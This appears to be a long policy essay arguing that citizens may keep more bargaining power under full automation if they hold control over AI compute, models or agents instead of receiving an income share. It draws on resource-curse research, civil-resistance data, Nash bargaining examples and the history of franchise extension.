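# Sharing AI capability rather than income to preserve citizens' bargaining power

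## Sharing AI's output or sharing control of AI

Societies can share the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) by paying people part of what AI systems produce or by giving them control over some of the systems. The choice matters less while most people work for a living, because employers and governments need them either way. It would matter much more if machines did most of the work, policing and fighting. People who lived on a payment would then depend on whoever set its size, and they might have nothing left to withhold if it were cut.

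An income share is a claim on what AI produces, without control over the systems that produce it. The dividend that Alaska's oil fund pays residents is an example from another industry. A capability share is control over some compute, models or AI agents, which the holder can direct, withhold or use independently. A village cooperative with its own AI server has a capability share, because its members can use the server to do their accounts, rent it out or switch it off.

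Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The amount can range from a single gaming computer to a warehouse full of graphics chips. A model is the trained program, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run those weights without the developer's permission. A doctor's practice might use an open-weight model to summarise notes on a computer that is never connected to the internet. An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. For example, to contest a user's parking fine, an agent looks up the rule, fills in the form and sends it.

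### Why employers and rulers have needed ordinary people

Bargaining power, or leverage, is a group's ability to get better terms because it can harm the other side, or do without it, if they reach no agreement. In a strike, the employer loses output and the strikers lose wages each day, so the settlement depends on how well each side could hold out. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if bargaining breaks down. A threat is credible when the other side believes that it would be carried out and would hurt.

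In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, Sterri credits this kind of pressure with bringing about democracy and much of the welfare state. Organised workers could stop production, and full-employment policies made them harder to replace. Political elites also feared revolution, especially after 1917.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it, argues that rulers needed taxes and military service from their citizens as well as work. It traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Soldiers and police also act as a direct check on the government, because any officer can refuse an order and a government that badly harms the population it recruits them from risks a mutiny.

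Full automation could remove all of this. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term labour-replacing AI for systems that do the vast majority of today's paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply, so that human labour has almost no market value. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) An employer using such systems loses nothing when people strike. Soldiers could be replaced too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who suppresses uprisings with a police force and army of completely loyal drones and robots.

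Citizens' position as taxpayers would weaken more slowly. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union. In its benchmark scenario, where public services expand with demand, automation raises value added by 12 per cent but shifts income from labour to capital, which these countries tax more lightly. Further automation of the public sector then strains budgets in all but two member states. The model probably understates the strain because it assumes full employment. Workers supply a smaller share of public revenue in this scenario, and governments have less money to pay them an income.

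Partial automation need not have these effects. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies using a model in which people move into the essential tasks that machines still cannot do, where workers are scarce and well paid. Labour keeps a lasting share of income as long as any such tasks remain. The loss of leverage discussed here applies to the case where machines can do every essential task.

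*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that humans will also retain the power to elect representatives and to regulate AI. Sterri doubts that votes are enough on their own. If someone tried to abolish elections in a country whose economy and defence ran without its citizens, it is unclear what means those citizens would have to resist.

### The intelligence curse and the case for diffusion

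In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) combine these worries into a single argument about incentives. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by credible threats. Labour-replacing AI removes the first motive, since money spent on schools or wages no longer earns a return once machines do the work for less. Surveillance and autonomous weapons weaken the second. They call the result the "intelligence curse", a world in which powerful actors have lost their incentive to invest in people.

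The name alludes to the "resource curse" of rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or minerals. Their governments have little reason to educate people they do not need to tax. Drago and Laine propose tracking the sources of public revenue for signs of the same problem. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Saudi Arabia, by comparison, gets 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

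Oil states differ widely, though, even among Drago and Laine's own cases. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, down from 263. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, on whom Drago and Laine rely here, attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers who feared revolt and bought off their subjects with welfare. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its fund now holds over 300,000 dollars per citizen. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, therefore overstates the analogy when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live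 in abject poverty. Most published studies of oil's political effects report harm to democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only in certain periods and places.

So resource income permits neglect without making it inevitable. Whether a state neglects its people depends on its prior institutions and the threat those people pose. This reading fits the case for preserving leverage fairly well. Drago and Laine add that AI would be worse than oil, because AI does not run out and oil still needs people to pump and guard it. They expect that Oman's route will no longer be available, because a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every revolt in advance.

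The resource curse could operate even if the income from AI doesn't stay with the model's developer. An AI company may be a poor match for an oilfield, since rivals can keep training cheaper or stronger models and competition may reduce its profits. But the income could go instead to whoever owns the chips, land and power stations, and ordinary people would be just as unnecessary for producing it.

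Drago and Laine propose hardening the world against AI catastrophes ("avert"), spreading AI widely ("diffuse"), and tying institutions more closely to citizens ("democratize"). Diffusion here means spreading control over AI capability to many independent holders, and it comes in two stages.

In the first stage, developers build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Examples include better interfaces, models that small firms can cheaply adapt to their local knowledge, affordable local computers, and open-weight models that hold down the prices large laboratories charge. Employers then need people for longer, which gives people time to acquire their own businesses, data and skills. Drago and Laine thought this stage could last some years. They wrote in April 2025, when the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. A faster trend would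 shorten the stage.

The later stage begins when people can rarely compete, even with good tools. Each person would then have agents aligned in detail to their own judgement and tastes. The agents would work in the economy, their user would collect the earnings, and the state would tax the user. This is the weaker half of the programme because it requires buyers to prefer an agent shaped by one person's taste to a cheaper general one, and the agent to run on hardware whose owner will not switch it off. Drago and Laine concede that augmentation is not a permanent fix, and they also rely on wide ownership and stronger democratic institutions.

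### An ordering by control

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, the economists Trammell and Ho (2026) start with ownership and arrange the main proposals for sharing wealth by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that earns the income.

| Arrangement | How it works | Control that citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners of robots make voluntary transfers, perhaps because other owners expect it of them | None |
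| Universal basic income | The state pays everyone cash | Votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms in their territory |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns capital and distributes the dividends | As above, and the state also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever the firm moves |
| Universal basic capital | Each person owns shares or other assets | Citizens vote and collect dividends themselves |
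| Universal basic capital with shut-off rights | Each person owns specific equipment fitted with a control device | Owners can direct the equipment, stop it or even destroy it |

Trammell and Ho call the last arrangement "kill switches" and offer it mainly to take the principle to its limit. A shut-off right lets an owner stop a specific piece of productive equipment, and is enforced by a device as well as by law. They compare it to a strike, because people who can no longer withhold labour could withhold some capital.

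The ranking is rough, as its makers admit. Citizens might have more say over firms through a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively than as millions of scattered shareholders. Shares can also come without votes, and a company's rules can give small shareholders a veto. A designer has to consider the rights attached to an asset as well as its place in the table.

Trammell and Ho use economists' usual arguments for aid in kind to explain why the state should give people control of AI rather than cash to buy whatever assets they like. People used to living off their labour may save too little, or be too confident that the payments will continue. Widely held capital may also protect its owners' neighbours, as the American Founders argued about guns. And a state may be able to manage a fund or install control devices more cheaply than individuals could.

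They also present the case against alarm. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to old, disabled and destitute people, whose labour it does not value highly, and nothing rules out such transfers continuing indefinitely. This is a real precedent, but a limited one, because most pensioners once worked and most workers expect to become pensioners, so the people who pay for pensions expect to benefit from them. There is no known case of a state continuing to support a whole population that had stopped being useful to it.

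Growiec and colleagues show that who owns capital matters even when incomes are equal. In their framework, taxing away all capital income and distributing it evenly would produce the same incomes as equal ownership. But a narrow group would still own the capital, and would have reason to hide income, move assets abroad and lobby for payments that grew more slowly than profits.

### Where compute, models and agents belong

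The ordering covers capital in general, including compute, so compute can appear on almost any row. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal for the state to cap the number of AI chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to everyone as a dividend. They find this equivalent to a capital tax with a basic income, so citizens would get an income share even though the scheme is about compute.

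In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute", under which everybody would get a slice of a future model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate, TechSpot reported. People who used their slice would direct real capability, while those who resold it each month would turn it back into cash. The slice would presumably sit in a company's data centre, where the company could cut it off, so it would offer people more choice than a basic income but less security than equipment they possess. By 2026, according to Weeks, Altman had lost some of his faith in basic income and preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Compute and equities differ greatly in practice. Equities held through a public fund belong in the middle of the table, and compute that citizens can direct or stop belongs near the bottom.

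Models are a less clear case, because one person's copy doesn't deprive anyone else of theirs. People who have an open-weight model can do without a supplier, which gives them some leverage, but they can't put pressure on others by withholding a model that everyone else can download. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), which argues for treating compute and models as public infrastructure, says open weights are necessary for auditing but insufficient, because the compute needed for training is the tighter constraint.

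Growiec and colleagues model output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where physical capital K, including chips and robots, combines with thinking done by humans (H) or AI software. Physical capital and thinking are complements because machines and instructions are of little use without each other. Once software can replace people at every essential task, firms can copy it onto all available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its share of income approaches one. The shares of human work and software approach zero, though software's share may rise sharply for a while first. This result assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes; a firm with a lasting monopoly on the best model could demand more. If the result holds, a claim on software earnings would dwindle as a claim on chips and robots became valuable.

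An agent needs a model and the compute to run it, so control over an agent is only as secure as control over both. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled, as a matter of justice, to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones or more of them. A public body could supply the agents, or the state could subsidise private ones. Either approach would widen access, but the provider could still switch the agents off.

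### Acting before the leverage is gone

Most of these schemes need the consent of the people who would lose by them, so timing matters. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, argue that by the time mass unemployment makes redistribution urgent, those who control the AI economy may be strong enough to avoid taxes and citizens may be too weak to impose them. They favour "predistribution", which gives people income-generating resources before the inequality arises. Their suggestions include training, national wealth funds, and treating compute as a public utility with a basic allocation for every citizen. Even a basic income could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest it in skills and technology. *Position* applies the same reasoning to taxes on AI use, and proposes that legislatures pass them while governments still have a reason to care.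 Sterri describes a "transition paradox" in which each worker whom AI replaces increases the need for new institutions but reduces the pressure to build them.

Huang and Manning's main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, home loans and business loans and helped to create a large middle class. It shows that a state can distribute assets on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about labour-replacing AI, because the education was valuable when employers wanted educated workers, and the beneficiaries were soldiers whom the country had just badly needed. Huang and Manning also expect that the political will for a large basic income may not form until labour markets collapse, and it is hard to see why voters would agree to hand out compute any earlier. The argument does establish that acting too late is riskier than acting too early, since a premature scheme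 wastes some money, but people who wait too long may no longer be able to obtain one.

### The order of decisions

Anyone who designs or judges a scheme has to settle several matters, and most of them depend on the ones before.

1. Which leverage should citizens keep? A substitute for the strike calls for different powers from a substitute for the soldier's refusal.
2. Would a capability share secure better terms than an income share of the same cost? The answer turns on what each side would get if bargaining broke down.
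3. What should people receive: agents, models, compute or shut-off rights?
4. Would the share last? An operator might withdraw it, or rich buyers collect it. It might also fall too far behind the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence, including those that developers have not released.
5. What would it cost in security? Wider access brings proliferation risk, the risk that a capability reaches people who would use it for serious harm.
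6. Could it deter a seizure of power, in which a small group takes unchecked control by a coup, with a privately built force or by dismantling legal limits from office?

The designer may have to revisit earlier questions after answering later ones. For example, if the only capability strong enough to deter a coup is also too dangerous to hand out, the designer has to go back to the third question or the first.

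## Decide which kinds of leverage citizens should keep

A scheme preserves bargaining power only if it lets citizens do something that the other side would make concessions to avoid. Citizens can apply this pressure in different ways, and automation affects each differently. Nurses can withhold a service by going on strike. Police officers can refuse an order to clear a square. A village with its own well and solar panels can withstand a threat to cut off its water and power. People can also expose abuse and organise against it, or fight.

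Scholars also divide power in other ways. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), for example, divides it into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. A list of acts is more useful to someone designing a scheme, who has to know what it would enable people to do.

| Leverage | Who comes under pressure | What makes it work | What automation does to it | AI capability that might replace it |
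|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding production | Employers, and governments that tax them | Workers are hard to replace and can hold out together | Gives employers a replacement | Compute or equipment that citizens can stop; data that developers still need |
| Refusing to enforce orders | Rulers and commanders | Orders pass through many people, any of whom can refuse | Takes those people out of the chain | None that a citizen can hold alone |
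| Meeting one's own needs | Whoever could cut people off | People control their own food, power and tools | Makes expertise cheaper, but may make land and energy dearer | Local models and machines with their own electricity |
| Exposing abuse and coordinating against it | Officials and firms that depend on voters, courts, customers or allies | Evidence reaches someone able to punish the abuse | Helps organisers, and also the people watching them | Private agents that audit, translate and organise |
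| Fighting | Rulers and their forces | Fighters inflict losses that troops cannot cheaply prevent | Favours the side with more machines | Autonomous weapons or tools for cyberattack |

### Withholding work and military service

A strike hurts an employer who cannot quickly replace the strikers. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong walked out because the government would not close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government then closed all but three border checkpoints. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) also describes nurses, grocers and warehouse workers elsewhere who won masks, gloves and hazard pay in the same months. Employers could not quickly replace any of these workers during an epidemic.

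Automation can weaken strikes long before it replaces every worker. Sterri points out that people who lose their jobs compete for those that remain, which lowers wages and weakens unions in those jobs too. Even when organised labour was strongest, Sterri adds, governments did little to tax capital and land, and a large dividend would probably depend on such taxes.

People without jobs might still have information to withhold. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool the rights to what they produce and have trusted intermediaries negotiate with AI developers over payment and permitted uses. A writer has little hope of negotiating alone, because information costs almost nothing to copy and competition drives its price towards zero. Vincent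 and colleagues also want governments to make clear that such alliances do not break competition law.

The threat to withhold data works only while developers need new material from people. Even then, refusing to license work may not prevent developers from obtaining it, since they have trained models on scraped and sometimes pirated work, and some try to train on the output of a rival's model. Translators who form a union today cannot remove their old translations from a model already trained on them. Data bargaining could supplement other leverage during the transition, but relying on it alone to replace the strike would be risky.

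Citizens' leverage as soldiers depended on technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared 443 country-years of war from thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved.

Onorato and colleagues date the change to 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were on average about 2 million soldiers larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century. The researchers find no such jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the "nation in arms".

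Mobilisation fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level after about 1970, once cruise missiles and other precise weapons let states strike from a distance. The evidence for this fall is thinner, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the two world wars account for most of the earlier peak. The link with railways is better supported. Countries with more track mobilised more people. Preparation for war probably doesn't explain this, because governments that expected a conflict often took over railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track.

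It is harder to establish whether mass armies won people the vote. A handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, and the argument that those who fight gain political rights goes back to ancient Athens. But Onorato and colleagues treat voting rights as something that might help a state raise an army, so their analysis does not test whether service brought the vote. Mass service also did not always lead to democracy. Russia was an autocracy when it made conscription universal in 1874. In China in the 1940s, soldiers of the People's Liberation Army fought for a movement that had abolished landlords' privileges, but they did not get competitive elections. A state that needs everyone to serve may have to treat them as equals and still not let them choose the government.

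Rights did not depend on mass armies alone. After 1970, when citizens had become less necessary as soldiers, popular movements helped to end Soviet-backed rule in Eastern Europe and apartheid in South Africa. Economies still ran on citizens' work, and governments still relied on human police. Full automation could remove the need for human soldiers, workers and police at about the same time, which has never happened before.

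### Why a refused order matters

Governments depend on the cooperation of officials and the public as well as soldiers and police. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that officials use discretion when they apply the law, and that even tax collection relies on most people complying without force. Soldiers and police matter most when that compliance breaks down, because a ruler then needs people willing to disperse hostile crowds.

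Research on campaigns to topple governments or end occupations gives some idea of how often such pressure works. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of the pair's 2011 book, describes a dataset of 323 campaigns. It counts a campaign as a success only if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and its activities contributed discernibly to the result. The Greek resistance to Nazi occupation does not count as a full success, because it did not cause the Germans to leave on its own.

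Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is partly that far more people can join a boycott or stay at home than can live as guerrillas. Large numbers make it hard for a government to carry on as before, and they also affect the people giving and receiving orders. Soldiers risk more, personally and politically, by shooting unarmed demonstrators than by shooting at rebels. They can also change sides more safely, since a movement that does not kill its opponents is unlikely to kill deserters. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to fire on demonstrators and the government fell.

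The Philippines in 1986 shows how several kinds of leverage can work together. Half a million trained volunteers had prepared to monitor the presidential election, and monitors disputed Ferdinand Marcos's claim to have won. Filipinos then held a general strike, boycotted state media and businesses owned by his cronies, and withdrew their money from state-controlled banks. When a faction of the army rebelled, unarmed civilians surrounded its barracks to shield it from loyal troops. Marcos soon left on an American military helicopter. Nobody can say which pressure was decisive, but the bank withdrawals are a useful precedent for a capability share because people pressured the government by withholding assets as well as labour.

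The advantage of nonviolent campaigns remains after statistical controls for the regime's type, repression and strength. But soldiers may abandon a government because they already expect it to fall, in which case the defections are partly a result of the campaign's success. The researchers also drew their violent and nonviolent cases from different sources, and a list of major campaigns will miss movements that police crushed at the start. Nonviolent campaigns also had no advantage when the aim was secession. None of them succeeded, and only four of the forty-one violent ones did.

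Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth later extended the data to 2019 and found that their success rate was as high as 65 per cent in the 1990s, but less than 34 per cent since 2010. The average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s, but since 2010 it has involved 1.3 per cent at its peak.

Chenoweth attributes this mainly to the movements themselves, which have relied on marches more than strikes, and on social media, where the authorities can watch them. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns of the 2010s had violent fringes, up from about a third in earlier decades. A few years earlier, Chenoweth had put more emphasis on governments learning to counter them. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists the methods Chenoweth identified: keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and shoring up claims to legitimacy.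 The two explanations overlap, since an infiltrator can provoke the violence that discredits a movement.

Greater brutality is a less convincing explanation. According to Peace Science Digest, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, but mass killings of their supporters became rarer. This happened before capable AI agents existed, so citizens' leverage can weaken even when the police are human.

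AI agents could help movements with some of these problems. Chenoweth finds that campaigns organised online gather crowds quickly but struggle to plan, negotiate and stay together. Agents could track what local groups have agreed, translate between them, arrange strike pay and prepare for talks. That might raise participation and so increase the economic cost of ignoring a campaign.

An AI agent working for demonstrators cannot replace a soldier's refusal to obey orders, because that refusal has to come from someone on the government's side. A conscript may have a cousin in the crowd and will have to live among these people afterwards. A reliably controlled drone has no such ties, so a larger crowd does not make it more likely to disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions that this makes AI attractive to governments, since systems they control would not build independent power bases or challenge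 authority out of personal conviction.

Some human enforcers, such as commanders, technicians and suppliers, would remain for a while, and their refusal could still stop an operation. But a ruler could pay, vet and watch a few thousand specialists more easily than an army recruited from the whole population.

Any replacement for the soldier's refusal therefore has to be part of how the state enforces its orders. A law could require human officers to approve each use of force and give them the means to stop it. Engineers could build systems that reject unlawful orders, with safeguards so that no single official can change the rules. Citizens might also own the data centres that run police systems and threaten to switch them off, but a government would have strong reasons to buy its own. Anyone who wants to preserve this kind of leverage should start with the rules for police and military systems,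 because giving every citizen a personal AI agent would not change the chain of command.

### Self-provision, exposure and force

It is harder to coerce people by withholding necessities when they can meet their own needs. Chenoweth cites India's independence movement, Poland's Solidarity movement, and Black liberation groups in South Africa and the United States, all of which built institutions to deal with problems that governments had neglected. Gandhi considered this "constructive program" as important as noncooperation. In 2020 American mutual-aid networks, which had organised food and emergency money during the pandemic, quickly began raising bail money for people arrested at antiracism protests.

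Self-provision mostly helps people hold out while they apply some other pressure, because a government that has no use for a village loses nothing when the village feeds itself. AI could make holding out easier by giving a small community medical, legal and engineering knowledge that it would otherwise buy from outside. The community would still need land, water, electricity and spare parts. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable in an economy that looked rich. A scheme that distributes models to make people more independent should therefore also secure some of these physical inputs.

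Exposure depends even more on other people's power. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred nonviolent protesters in Dili, the capital of East Timor, and a British cameraman filmed the killings. Broadcasters soon showed the film around the world, and the independence movement changed its strategy to use the outrage. The film mattered because Indonesia cared about its standing with other countries. Yet East Timor voted on independence only in 1999, after an economic crisis and a mass uprising had removed Indonesia's president and his successor had come under heavy international pressure.

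AI agents could make it much easier to expose official misconduct. A citizen's agent might compare a ministry's budget with the payments people received, or find everyone else with the same complaint. But officials could use similar tools to identify the organisers and flood the public with false accounts. And if voters, courts, foreign governments and customers can no longer act against an official, the official can stay in power even when the evidence is good.

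Violent revolt has a poor record. By Chenoweth's count, only 8 per cent of violent revolutions in the 2010s succeeded, and violence at the edges of a peaceful movement gives the authorities an excuse for repression. The violent campaigns that succeed tend to have a foreign sponsor or the mass support that peaceful campaigns rely on. Automation would probably make matters worse for rebels, because a government can replace a lost drone more easily than rebels can replace a person. Using civilian arms or rival armed forces to deter a coup is a somewhat different matter, since a deterrent may work without a battle.

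### When a promised dividend stops

A government could pay each adult 1,000 dollars a month from taxes on AI companies, then announce that the payments will end. By then, citizens would depend on the state for their income, which would give it the economic leverage over them that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

If nurses, electricians and lorry drivers went on strike in a partly automated country, companies would lose output and the treasury would lose revenue within days. In a fully automated country, a strike would cost the government nothing, and refusing to use a government chatbot would mainly inconvenience the people who refused. But if citizens had the right to shut off a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity, they could deprive companies of the output it produced and the government of the tax on that output, for as long as neither could rent capacity elsewhere.

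They could also protest in the streets. If the same share of the population took part as in the average campaign of the 1990s, the crowd would number 270,000. At the average share since 2010, it would number 130,000. Human police might hesitate to clear the streets, especially if their own families had lost the dividend, so a shrewd government would exempt police families from the cut. If machines policed the streets, the crowd could still block roads and attract attention, but the government would not have to fear a mutiny.

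A town with its own power, food and local AI system could survive for months without government payments. That would give residents time to bring a court case or wait for an election, but it wouldn't make the government resume paying. Ministers could even use the town's self-sufficiency against them, as proof that people no longer needed the money.

Citizens' agents could easily expose the decision by adding up the missing payments and tracing where the tax revenue went instead. This would put real pressure on a government that faced an upcoming election or a court with the power to freeze its accounts, but a government that faced neither could let the reports circulate without restoring the payments.

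Attacking the data centres would be a poor choice because it would destroy the source of the dividend, invite a violent response from better-equipped forces, and drive away soldiers and officials who might otherwise sympathise. In the fully automated country, the shut-off rights would therefore be citizens' main direct leverage over the treasury. Exposure and self-provision would help them use those rights together and for longer.

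### Name the threat, its target and the cost

Anyone who claims that a scheme preserves leverage should be able to say what citizens would threaten to do, whom they would threaten, and what that party would lose by ignoring them. A proposal to give every citizen an AI agent doesn't meet this test as it stands, because it specifies only a tool. A threat by hospital staff to stay away from work until the government closes the border does meet it, because the government is clearly the target and would face an epidemic with too few nurses if it refused.

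An estimate of how much a threat would cost its target has to allow for the target's alternatives. Suppose a village cooperative threatens to stop renting out its AI server. If it did, its customer would lose only the difference between the village's price and the next supplier's, which may be a few dollars a day. The server could still be worth having for the village's own use, but it gives the village almost no power over its customer.

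The cost also has to be significant compared with what the target gains. In the dividend example, the government saves 96 billion dollars a year by ending the payments. If shutting down a tenth of the data centres costs it 5 billion in lost tax, the threat is real but probably too small to change the decision on its own. If the operator can override the shut-off device, the government loses nothing.

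## Compare a share of income with a share of capability

A government could promise citizens a fifth of national output as a dividend, or give them data-centre capacity that it expects to be worth about as much. Both might cost the owners of AI the same and leave citizens equally well off while they last. Growiec and colleagues rate universal basic capital and a basic income funded by capital taxes as the policies most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality, provided that the basic income rises with capital income. The dividend and the data-centre capacity differ in what citizens could still get if the owners, or a government on their side, wanted to renegotiate.

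### How disagreement payoffs set the terms

The usual way to estimate this comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) explain that Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If they are dividing a fixed sum and have equal bargaining weights, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds.

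Suppose that total output is 100 with an agreement, and that without one citizens would have 2 and owners 95. The agreement therefore adds 3. If citizens received 4, they would gain 2 and the owners would gain 1, so the product of the two gains would be 2. If citizens received 3.5, each side would gain 1.5 and the product would be 2.25, the highest possible.

With equal weights, a shortcut gives the same answer:

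citizens' settlement = (total output − gap) ÷ 2

The gap is the owners' disagreement payoff minus the citizens'. Here it is 93, so the citizens' settlement is half of 7, or 3.5. Need and fairness play no part in the calculation. Citizens can improve their terms by raising what they would have without the owners, or by lowering what the owners would have without them. Each unit of either change adds half a unit to the citizens' settlement.

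### Three cases with the same total output

The figures below are invented, and total output under an agreement is 100 in every case.

| Situation | Citizens alone | Owners alone | What agreement adds | Citizens get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens have only a promise of 20 | 2 | 95 | 3 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| Citizens control capacity and act together | 15 | 76 | 9 | 19.5 | 80.5 |
| Only 30 per cent of holders act together, and owners have spare capacity | 4.5 | 95 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 95.25 |

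The promised 20 does not enter the first calculation. If the payments stopped, citizens would still get 2 from gardens, odd jobs and other sources, while the owners' machines kept producing. An agreement might still be worth 3 because it keeps the peace. That gives the owners a reason to pay 3.5, and anything above that depends on their goodwill or on someone who can compel them.

In the second case, citizens hold capacity that would be worth 15 if they used it only for themselves. The owners would lose 19 without it, since a large integrated system gets more out of the same chips. Citizens end up with 19.5, which is almost as much as the promised dividend and 16 more than they could defend with a promise alone. Of that gain, 6.5 comes from their greater independence and 9.5 from the owners' greater need for them.

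The third case starts with the same capacity, but most holders don't join in and lose their share. The 30 per cent who act together can produce 4.5 for themselves. The owners switch on idle data centres and get 95 without them, so the settlement is only 4.75. Poor coordination causes most of the loss. With the same 30 per cent acting together but no spare capacity, the owners would have got 89.3 on their own and citizens would have got 7.6.

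Capacity that people can use for themselves also gives them a floor. If all the holders stayed united but the owners had enough spare machines to make 85 alone, an agreement would add nothing, and citizens would still have their 15. A right only to switch equipment off gives them no such floor. Citizens who could cut the owners to 76, but had no use for the capacity themselves, would have 2 alone and would get 13 by agreement. Once the owners had enough spare machines to make 95 alone, those citizens would fall back to 3.5.

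### Which assumptions could reverse the ranking

United holders of capacity would still get more than citizens with only a promise if the sides had unequal negotiating skill. *Bargaining Theory* gives a version of Nash's formula in which the sides have different weights, so that one side might take 80 per cent of what agreement adds and the other 20. Whatever the weights, citizens with only a promise would get between 2 and 5, while united holders would get between 15 and 24. Fear of a breakdown would also change little. If citizens' satisfaction rose only with the square root of what they received, they would be more cautious and would settle for 3.4 with a promise and 19.4 with capacity.

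Lost output would matter more. If dividing hardware among many holders reduced total output from 100 to 95, and the disagreement payoffs stayed the same, united holders would get 17. They would still do much better than people whose dividend had lapsed, but worse than people still receiving theirs.

The ranking depends most on whether someone can enforce the promise. If a court could make the owners pay 20 whatever they preferred, citizens would have 20 without any new agreement, slightly more than the 19.5 that united holders can expect. A designer therefore has to compare the chance that the promise is kept with the chance that the holders stay united. Suppose that a broken promise leaves citizens with 3.5 and that they care only about the average outcome. The dividend is then better than a capability share with reliably united holders only if the promise is at least 97 per cent likely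 to be kept. If the holders are as divided as those in the third case, an 8 per cent chance is enough. If they are as likely to be united as divided, the chance has to be about 52 per cent.

These percentages depend on the invented figures, but they show why it would be a mistake to prefer capability over income as a general rule. A share of capability may be worse than a dividend from a fairly unreliable government if few people would use their shares together.

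### Why promises lapse with the threat

How likely a government is to keep a promise depends partly on why it made the promise. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave votes to poorer people, who would then tax them, because the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. A crisis or a depression might make revolt possible this year, but once the crisis passed, the elite would have no reason to keep paying. The poor knew this, so they wanted the power to set future taxes themselves.

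In their model, the poor can credibly threaten a revolution in some years and not in others. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. When the threat is credible, the elite can extend the vote, which lets the poor majority set taxes permanently, or it can keep control and pay the poor. Taxes have a ceiling because people would hide their work from the tax collector if rates rose too far.

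An invented example shows how the frequency of the threat of revolution matters. Citizens have an income of 2 a year without transfers, and the highest feasible tax would give them another 18. A revolution would leave them with the equivalent of 12 a year, and they value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. If the threat returned in one year out of ten, payments made only in threatening years would leave them with the equivalent of about 5.4 a year, so they would revolt unless they got the vote, which would bring them 20 every year. If the threat returned in nine years out of ten, payments alone would leave them with the equivalent of 18.4 a year, and the elite could keep its power. With these figures, payments become enough to prevent a revolt when the threat is present slightly more than half the time.

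Acemoglu and Robinson point out that British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867, the year of the second great extension of the vote, to almost 19 per cent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. The timing fits their theory, although governments might also have expanded schooling because industry needed it, a reason they would not have in a fully automated economy. Their evidence about motives is also disputed. They quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, to show that he acted from fear of rebellion, but Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a Passage in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?"* that they misinterpret his statements.

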